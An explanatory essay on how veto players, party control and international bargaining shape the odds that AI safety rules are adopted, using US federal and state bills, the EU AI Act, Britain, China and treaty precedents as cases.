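George Tsebelis built a general theory on this idea in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone who has to agree before the law can change. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they will all accept. An extra player who wants the same things as an existing one adds no obstacle, so two chambers under one party should block fewer changes than chambers under rival parties.

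Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies similar reasoning to Congress. Opponents can delay most Senate bills indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 senators vote to end debate. If all 100 senators are ranked from most to least supportive of such a bill, whether it passes depends on the 60th. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so in the Senate it depends on the 67th.

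In a hypothetical example, federal AI safety rules range from 0 (no duties) to 10 (a ban), and current law is at 0. Each politician has a preferred point and accepts any bill closer to that point than current law is, so their limit is twice their preferred point. The 60th senator prefers 3, the 67th prefers 2 and the president prefers 1, so their limits are 6, 4 and 2. Congress could pass a bill at 4 over the president's veto if the House also had the votes. A bill at 5 would fail even if 60 senators supported it. If an accident moved the president's preferred point from 1 to 3, the limit for the whole system would rise from 4 to 6.

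The model puts everything on one scale, which is a serious simplification for AI bills. A senator may like a bill's safety duties and still vote against it because it overrides state laws.

### From committee to the president's desk

A new bill first goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing or a markup, the session in which members amend and vote on it. Most bills go no further, and a chair can stop one by never scheduling it. When the FRONTIER Act reached the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026, its chairman, Brett Guthrie, was noncommittal about any comprehensive AI bill. "I'm not sure if we'll get there before the election," he said, according to Buchanan.

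Bills that leave committee need time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders control. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had said days earlier that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. A majority of House members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but Democrats would have needed some Republicans to defy their leaders and sign.

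The Senate's 60-vote threshold can stop even a bill that almost nobody in the House opposes. The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. It left committee 52 to 0, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and passed the House 417 to 3. Senate Democrats then blocked it in a 57 to 43 vote (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

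A bill with support from both parties can get through the last stages quickly. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November 2026 to advance a law on energy and construction permits, and the House debated the Senate's version on 1 December. President Trump signed it two days later, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). But this followed long preparation, in which the committee held 18 hearings on permitting during that Congress and heard from 81 expert witnesses.

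A forecaster can turn these stages into a forecast by multiplying the chances of clearing each one, given that the bill has cleared those before it. With invented chances of 40% in committee, 70% on the House floor, 30% in the Senate and 40% for the president's signature, the result is about 3%. The president might sign only 10% of all possible AI safety bills, but the chance used here is higher because a bill that has already won over several senators from his party is probably easier for him to accept.

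### One draft, eleven bills

The Great American AI Act shows how much of a sponsor's work goes into getting past the early veto points. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It combined safety rules with workforce programmes, AI education and a national research computing resource.

The draft's safety rules covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger was imminent, and pay a licensed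 outside body to check their compliance twice a year. In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI risk, thought this was the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, and joked that everyone's dislike of it showed it was a true compromise. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argued that Congress shouldn't pass it as written because it would block too many state laws.

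As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. If each had an independent 80% chance of approving its part, the chance that all eight would approve would be only 17% (0.8⁸). The real obstacle is smaller, since the Speaker can set deadlines for committees that share a bill, but the sponsors still had good reason to split theirs. They divided it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. Those assigned to the Science Committee cleared it in the summer, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills for a single vote in December.

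### The FRONTIER Act

The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
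- Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to keep an independent verifier, with access to their unredacted records at any time.

Bullock had complained that the June draft didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. The FRONTIER Act deals with the most dangerous cases by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Developers could challenge an order in court, and fines for ignoring one could reach $10 million per violation per day.

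The bill went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors, but the hearing Obernolte wanted that month depended on Guthrie. Lau and colleagues describe how Trahan began rewriting the bill for the incoming Democratic House. Under her version, developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does most of the work of building its successors, and have auditors check it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

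The House had not passed either version by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it under a new number. The chance that H.R. 9925, the current bill, will become law is therefore close to zero, but its main duties are a good deal more likely to become law by the end of 2028.

### The Senate talks and the proposed ban

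The main effort in the Senate was a bill on catastrophic risk that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating. It began with two advantages, because Thune, the Republican majority leader, controlled the schedule and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. They also discussed giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model's release.

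Cruz had already postponed a July markup when Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a bill within a week. Her next report described disagreements over how far the bill should go. By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Thune and Cruz could schedule a vote, but they couldn't reach 60 votes without Democrats. A forecaster who sharply raised the odds on 10 September would have had to lower them almost at once. News that a bill is "expected soon" should therefore usually move a forecast only a little.

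The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts from a much weaker position. Neither of its main sponsors, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, is a Republican. Crowell & Moring report that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has based his own framework on the bill, so the ban will have advocates in the next Congress. But to become law, it would need the signature of a president who calls the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

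### The fight over state laws

Preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same matter, has been the hardest part of almost every federal proposal. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The filibuster didn't stop the moratorium, because budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate. The vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

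Republicans tried again that November, when Trump demanded one federal standard. Congress didn't act, and in December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers his objections to each later step, including the Federal Trade Commission's July 2026 proposal to treat some state AI rules as preempted.

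Even without a federal statute, the administration has had some influence on state laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The lawsuits may have encouraged this, although Colorado's legislators had their own reasons to reconsider the law.

Preemption is also what Republicans and much of the industry want in return for accepting federal duties. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would require a compromise between the parties even with Republicans in charge of Congress. The Great American AI Act offered such a compromise but drew objections over its scope. Trahan's office expected it to replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with California's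 requirement to publish summaries of training data. Bullock thought courts would read the phrase "specifically regulating the development" more broadly than the sponsors intended, since no earlier federal law used it. He would have accepted a narrower deal, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

The FRONTIER Act came close to this. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas, but would leave in place state laws on how people use AI, children and general consumer protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill dropped the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent. In September, ARI and other groups asked the Senate to set a strong federal minimum while letting states go further.

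Trahan's November rewrite turns the federal rules from a ceiling into a floor, so a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal law does. If Congress required one audit a year and Illinois required two, Illinois could keep its rule under a floor but not under a ceiling. Courts could still struggle to decide whether a state law is more protective if its audit rules are stricter than the federal ones but its incident reporting rules are looser.

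A floor should win votes among Democrats, but it gives companies much less of what they wanted. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". Under a floor, developers could face stricter federal duties and still have to follow different rules in each state. Trahan's change may therefore help the bill pass the House but make it less likely to become law.

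### Democrats in Congress, Trump in the White House

In November 2026 Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Republicans had 173 House seats when Lau and colleagues wrote. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
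| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Democrats could find the four Republican senators they need to break a filibuster. Josh Hawley already has an AI liability bill with a Democrat, and Thune says Congress can put guardrails around the gravest risks without losing the AI race. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans would have to vote against a president from their own party. Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster by majority vote, but Trump would veto most of the additional bills that passed.

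Trump said in September that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which Reuters took as an indication that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. This is some evidence of his position, but weaker than a formal threat to veto a particular bill. He could also find it harder to veto a large bill he wants, such as the annual defence act, over a few AI safety clauses.

Political scientists disagree about how much divided government matters. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that Congress passed major laws about as often under divided government as under unified government between 1946 and 1990. Krehbiel's model helps explain this, since even a unified government rarely has 60 senators. Sarah Binder objected in *Stalemate* (2003) that Mayhew counted laws without considering how many problems needed one. She measured deadlock as the share of issues on the agenda that Congress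 failed to address, and found more of it under divided government. Her measure is more useful for forecasting AI safety policy, because the issue is already on the agenda and a forecaster needs to predict whether Congress will deal with it.

Control of the committees also changes in January. Democratic chairs will be able to hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's consent, and they will decide which AI bills advance. They may also obstruct one another. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

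*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington event on 1 December where a moderator asked three people from different sides of the preemption debate about a comprehensive federal AI law. Butler didn't expect a president to sign one within a year, and Utah legislator Doug Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass one in that time. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that the result would be comprehensive. A forecaster should probably give a narrow reporting duty a much higher chance than a full framework.

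### Executive orders

A president can avoid most of these veto points by issuing an executive order. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used a 1950 law on defence production to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, and Congress did not vote on either decision.

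Trump's order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, set up voluntary government reviews of new models. This was a quick change of direction for an administration that, as Bullock notes, had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. He traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

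Ten days after the order, the administration went much further and used export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a related model, Fable 5. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The order had expressly disclaimed licensing, so it was a poor guide to what officials would do within two weeks. The FRONTIER Act would rule out such improvised emergency measures by making its suspension orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

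An executive order has to rest on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give the president, and courts can strike it down if it exceeds those powers. It can't appropriate new money or create a general right for victims to sue. An order is therefore a realistic way to set up a testing programme or temporarily restrict one model, but it is poorly suited to creating a liability regime.

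A forecast that an executive order will be in force at a later date has to allow for revocation. Suppose a president has a 40% chance of ordering mandatory testing by the end of 2027, and such an order would have a 50% chance of surviving until the end of 2029, after the next president takes office. The chance that the order will be in force at the end of 2029 is then 20%.

### Why SB 53 passed after SB 1047 failed

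State bills face fewer veto points, and governors sign most of what reaches them. Five frontier safety bills since 2024 nonetheless had quite different fates:

| Bill | Main duties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Shutdown capability, yearly outside audits, no release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Signed, September 2025 |
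| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 after amendment, with some power for a state agency to write rules | Signed, December 2025 |
| Utah HB 286 | Public safety and child protection plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Died in the state Senate, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, with independent audits | Adopted, 2026 |

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let California's attorney general sue developers that broke its rules. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out large models. He wrote that smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

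Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Scott Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas and left out the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits and the rule against releasing dangerous models. Newsom could now sign a bill that followed the advice he had asked for and that Anthropic supported.

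In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for applying only to very large models. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same limit and puts its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue. The veto message was thus an unreliable guide to what he would accept. How much each bill demanded of developers seems to have mattered more, though the Senate's defeat of the federal moratorium between the two bills may also have made it easier for a governor to act.

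SB 53, the lighter bill, achieved less. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has little power to require more detail.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes to the RAISE Act instead of vetoing it or signing it as passed. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul agreed to sign it in December after legislators accepted changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Someone who correctly forecast that the bill would become law could therefore still have been wrong about what the law would say.

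Illinois then went further than either state by requiring audits. SB 315 requires auditors to be competent and follow "generally accepted" standards, but it doesn't explicitly empower any agency to define these terms, and developers pay their own auditors. Bullock fears that auditors will compete by being lenient. Leaving the details vague may have made the audit requirement easier to pass, but the bill may also have benefited from OpenAI's support and from other states having shown that a frontier safety law could avoid a veto.

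The failure of Utah's HB 286 is the best evidence that light duties aren't enough to get a bill passed. The bill resembled SB 53 and had a Republican sponsor, Fiefia, in a Republican state. It cleared a House committee with no votes against. Then the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill went no further. A Republican legislature has reason to listen to a Republican president, even though he can't veto state bills. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the letter doesn't seem to have hurt him with voters. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

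Five bills are too few to separate the effects of their text, timing and party politics. Still, all three laws came from states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers.

### What predicts adoption in the states

*Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, by Parinandi and his co-authors, offers a larger set of cases on party control, covering 181 state bills. They matched the bills to legislators' recorded votes and read each one to see whether it aimed to protect the public or preserve equal opportunity. They counted a ban on hiring software that rejects people because of their names as consumer protection, but not a commission to attract investment in data centres.

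The Democratic advantage they found was concentrated in consumer protection bills. Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that the parties did not clearly differ on the other bills. Frontier safety bills are more like consumer protection bills than the others, so a forecaster should give party control more weight when predicting an audit duty than a research grant. Parinandi also warned that Democrats competing for data centre investment had become more hesitant to regulate the industry.

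The researchers also looked for diffusion, the spread of a policy from one state to others, but found that a state was not significantly more likely to adopt AI laws once other states had done so. Parinandi expected copying to become more common later, and frontier safety laws suggest that it has. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in the New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical to those in SB 53, and says the Great American AI Act copied some of them almost word for word.

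Few of the study's bills are likely to have dealt with catastrophic risk, but its finding on party control matters more now that Democrats have taken full control of six more states in November 2026. Legislators there can start from a text that is already law elsewhere, and a forecaster could reasonably give an SB 53-style bill in one of those states better odds than it had a year earlier. A bill that restores the parts of SB 1047 that Wiener removed should get lower odds.

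## Do the same patterns hold in other countries and between states?

Veto points alone do not decide what governments adopt. The European Union adopted binding duties for the most capable AI models in 2024, even though a major EU law needs a proposal from the European Commission and the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, where 27 national governments vote. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill, yet British ministers were still arguing about what to propose in late 2026.

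### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's release then surprised people who had worked on EU AI policy for years. In June 2023 the Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a version that put duties on the developers of these models.

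Serious resistance came late, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that November that these developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The start-ups Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied against stricter rules, and their governments hoped they would compete with the American companies.

France, Germany and Italy contain about 47% of the EU's population, but they couldn't stop the law on their own. It needed the votes of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the population. Governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if there are at least four of them, so the three countries needed one more.

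They did win concessions. Under the compromise of December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and most must document how their models work. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and most European developers were below that threshold at the time. All 27 governments endorsed the compromise in February 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

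The EU's many veto points therefore weakened the duties but didn't stop them. One reason they survived is that they were part of a much larger law that most governments wanted. European elections were due in June 2024, and a long fight over one chapter could have delayed the rest of the law. Party control explains little, because no party has a majority in the Parliament and the final text passed there by 523 votes to 46.

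Europeans relied on American models, but American companies also wanted to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people, so they were unlikely to leave over some testing and paperwork. Most of the companies that would bear the cost were foreign, and the strongest objections came from the countries with their own developers.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission refused, but that November it proposed a narrower delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay became law on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, now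 start in August 2028.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. This fits the argument about costs, because the high-risk duties affect thousands of European businesses, while the systemic-risk duties affect a handful of mostly American ones. But it fits equally well with the more mundane explanation that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, while the code of practice for general-purpose models had been out for a year.

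Schiff expected major rules to become harder to update once the Act was law. Postponing part of the Act turned out to be fairly easy. The Omnibus that did this took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the Act itself. Adding new duties could still be hard.

In *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (2025), Mark and Morison argue that the United States, the EU and China have all softened their approach to AI regulation since 2024. The Omnibus is further evidence of this for high-risk systems. But the documents they draw on end in early 2025 and mostly concern automated decisions by public bodies, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that rules for frontier developers will follow the same trend.

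### Britain's missing bill

The British government's promises go back more than two years:

- **June 2024:** Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".
- **17 July 2024:** The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". It named no AI bill.
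- **November 2024:** Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate within a year and make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.
- **June 2025:** The *Guardian* reported that Kyle now planned a broader bill, also covering copyright, for the next parliamentary session.
- **12 October 2026:** The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

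No UK frontier AI bill had appeared when Mondaq published *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* in autumn 2026, a few months after Andy Burnham became prime minister.

A forecaster in July 2024 had good reason to expect a law. Labour had won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons. The House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them, and by convention it doesn't vote down a manifesto promise. Robert Thomson and colleagues studied more than 20,000 election pledges in 12 countries for *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017) and found that parties governing alone were the most likely to keep theirs.

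Most of the problems were inside the government. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes ministers struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. A government with a majority can pass its bill, but it first has to agree on one and find time for it. Copyright made this harder. The dispute over AI companies' use of creative work had already held up a separate data bill in Parliament, and Kyle's broader plan would have brought that dispute into the AI bill.

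Dependence on the United States probably mattered too. In early 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. Britain also needs American cooperation to examine frontier models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models, and the AI Security Institute had only just resumed its tests. The administration could withdraw that access again if it disliked a British law.

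The EU also depends on American AI, but it settled its rules in 2023, when President Biden was imposing reporting duties of his own. Britain was due to act on its promise under Trump. This timing may explain as much of the difference as the size of the EU's market does.

By October 2026 ministers had turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. Narayan said amendments would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans gave regulators no extra powers, set no dates and required nothing of developers.

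Her first complaint was soon out of date. Within two weeks the government had proposed a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. A forecaster waiting for something called an AI bill could easily have missed it. The clause also shows how a majority helps once ministers have made up their minds, because they can add a large power to a bill already most of the way through Parliament.

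A stricter proposal came in September, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit artificial superintelligence. It would also have the government monitor and restrict the resources used to build such systems, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). But individual MPs' bills rarely become law without government support, and this one had none. Ministers had also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models.

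In remarks his office released on 30 November, Burnham called the risks of frontier AI "huge" and said elected governments must shape the technology. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to discuss it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The government's tone is stronger than it was a year earlier, although the same party is in power with the same majority. A new prime minister and a summer of AI hacking incidents came within months of each other, so nobody can say which of them changed the government's position.

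### How China makes its rules

China's legislature almost never rejects a bill, and most Chinese AI rules don't go through it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes them with other ministries. It publishes a draft, collects comments for a few weeks and issues a final version. Opponents of a rule argue mostly in private. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes how scholars, companies and rival ministries influence a rule before and after the draft comes out.

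This process has produced binding rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), deepfakes (January 2023), generative AI services for the public (August 2023) and labels for AI-generated content (September 2025). The generative AI rules took effect only four months after the first draft.

The rules also became weaker in those four months. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final version calls for "effective measures" to improve the data, drops the three-month limit and exempts systems that companies don't offer to the Chinese public. California's governor and legislators softened their frontier AI bills in much the same way, but reporters could follow that process as it happened.

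Companies generally have to complete a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. This is close to a licensing system, which American politicians have proposed but not enacted. But the assessment mainly covers political and illegal content, so it counts as an AI safety policy only to the extent that officials also use it to check for catastrophic risks.

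China has made much less progress on a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025 and promised only to continue legislative work on AI. Officials probably dropped it because they wanted AI companies to help a weak economy and catch up with American ones, and preferred rules they could adjust quickly. In the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping called for more "laws and regulations" and for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. His statement should raise the odds of a general law only slightly, because two official plans have already included one and neither produced a law.

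One rule took four months while the general law disappeared, and the scope of the measures seems to have mattered more than party control or formal veto points. A narrow rule needs the agreement of a few ministries, while a general law affects nearly all of them. The Communist Party controlled the government throughout, and there were hardly any formal veto points in either case, so neither factor can explain the different outcomes.

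China's base rate is also hard to estimate because drafts that officials abandon inside a ministry leave no public record. Most published drafts become rules in some form, so someone who counts only those will conclude that China adopts nearly everything it considers.

### Two-level games

Agreements between states add another set of people who can block a policy. The political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations as a game on two levels in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other at the first level, and each also has to persuade the groups at home that can ratify or wreck the deal, which is the second level. Those groups may include a legislature, but also an army, a ministry or an industry.

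Putnam calls the set of deals that a country's ratifiers would accept its "win-set". Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose the US and China are negotiating a treaty to limit AI training. The US Senate will ratify it only if it allows at least 10 inspections of Chinese data centres a year, but China's army will accept no more than 6. No number works, even if both presidents want a deal. If engineers then develop chips that reliably report what they are doing, and the Senate becomes willing to accept as few as 4 inspections, both sides could agree on 4, 5 or 6. Narayan has suggested that Britain could help develop such verification technology, which would be one way for a country without a frontier industry to improve a treaty's chances.

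A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can refuse a concession by saying the Senate would never accept it and may get a better deal as a result. But it may leave no deal that both sides would accept, or a leader may sign one and then be unable to get it ratified. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons in June 1979, but the Senate never ratified it. Forecasts of signature and ratification should therefore be separate.

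A US treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators present, so from January 2027 it would need as many Republican votes in the Senate as a veto override does. A president can bypass the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president can usually abandon it.

Governments can sometimes enlarge the win-sets by trading one issue for another. Trump and Xi did this to some extent at their September 2026 summit in Washington, where the AI dialogue was one part of an eight-point package that also covered $30 billion of trade, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests the opposite approach for chips, leaving chip exports to other meetings so that the AI talks have a better atmosphere. That probably makes a modest agreement easier. But a deal that seriously limits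 training might have to include chips, because access to them is one of the few things China would want badly enough to accept inspections.

### Which treaties are comparable?

Four agreements come up often in discussions of an AI treaty. The times below run from the first formal proposal or round of talks to signature.

| Agreement | Time | Verification | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles (1972) | 2½ years | Each side's own satellites | Both militaries, which kept the missiles they had |
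| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly 4 years | None | Militaries, many of which saw little use for the weapons |
| INF Treaty, US–Soviet ban on ground-launched medium-range missiles (1987) | 6 years | Inspectors on site | Both militaries, which destroyed 2,692 missiles |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | 9 months | National reports on production and trade | Chemical companies, and later rich countries that helped poorer ones pay |

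The Montreal Protocol looks like the most encouraging precedent. Like the protocol, a limit on AI training would put most of the cost on a few companies. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, supported international limits in 1986 because it expected to sell substitutes and preferred a rule that also applied to its foreign competitors. Frontier developers might also prefer a rule that applied to their foreign competitors, but nobody has a substitute for a more capable model. The nine months also understate how long the process took, since chemists had published their warning about the ozone layer in 1974.

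The missile treaties are closer to AI in military value. Both superpowers gave up something they wanted because each could check on the other. Satellites can also detect a large data centre, but they can't show what it is computing. Better algorithms are a further problem, which missile negotiators didn't face. If developers learn to get the same capability from a tenth of the computation, a fixed limit on training computation allows models it was meant to prevent.

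The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can be adopted without achieving its aim. Governments agreed to it partly because it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Talks on adding verification collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement partly because inspectors might learn drug companies' secrets. AI developers would raise the same objection to inspections of their work.

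Schiff offers aviation as another model, which has some of the most strictly enforced international rules of any industry. Governments have a strong reason to follow common aviation standards because their airlines need other countries to let their planes land. But a government that trains a powerful AI system in secret doesn't need anyone's permission to use it.

In all of these cases, governments signed something. A fair reference class would also include failures, such as the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. It would also include the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 and had produced no treaty more than a decade later. Leaving such cases out makes agreement look much more likely than it is.

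### Summits and declarations

AI summits have produced declarations without binding limits. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm. It led to an international scientific report but did not require anyone to restrict a model. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments.

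The United States and Britain then refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025. More than 80 countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi a year later, but it relied on voluntary measures. The number of signatures is a poor guide to how close governments are to a treaty, because almost any government might sign a text that doesn't bind it.

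One binding AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, after about two years of negotiation. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but excludes national defence. A question that asks only whether countries will sign "a binding AI treaty" has therefore already resolved yes, even though the convention has had no effect on frontier training.

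### The US–China dialogue

Talks between the United States and China are more important for catastrophic risk, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI.

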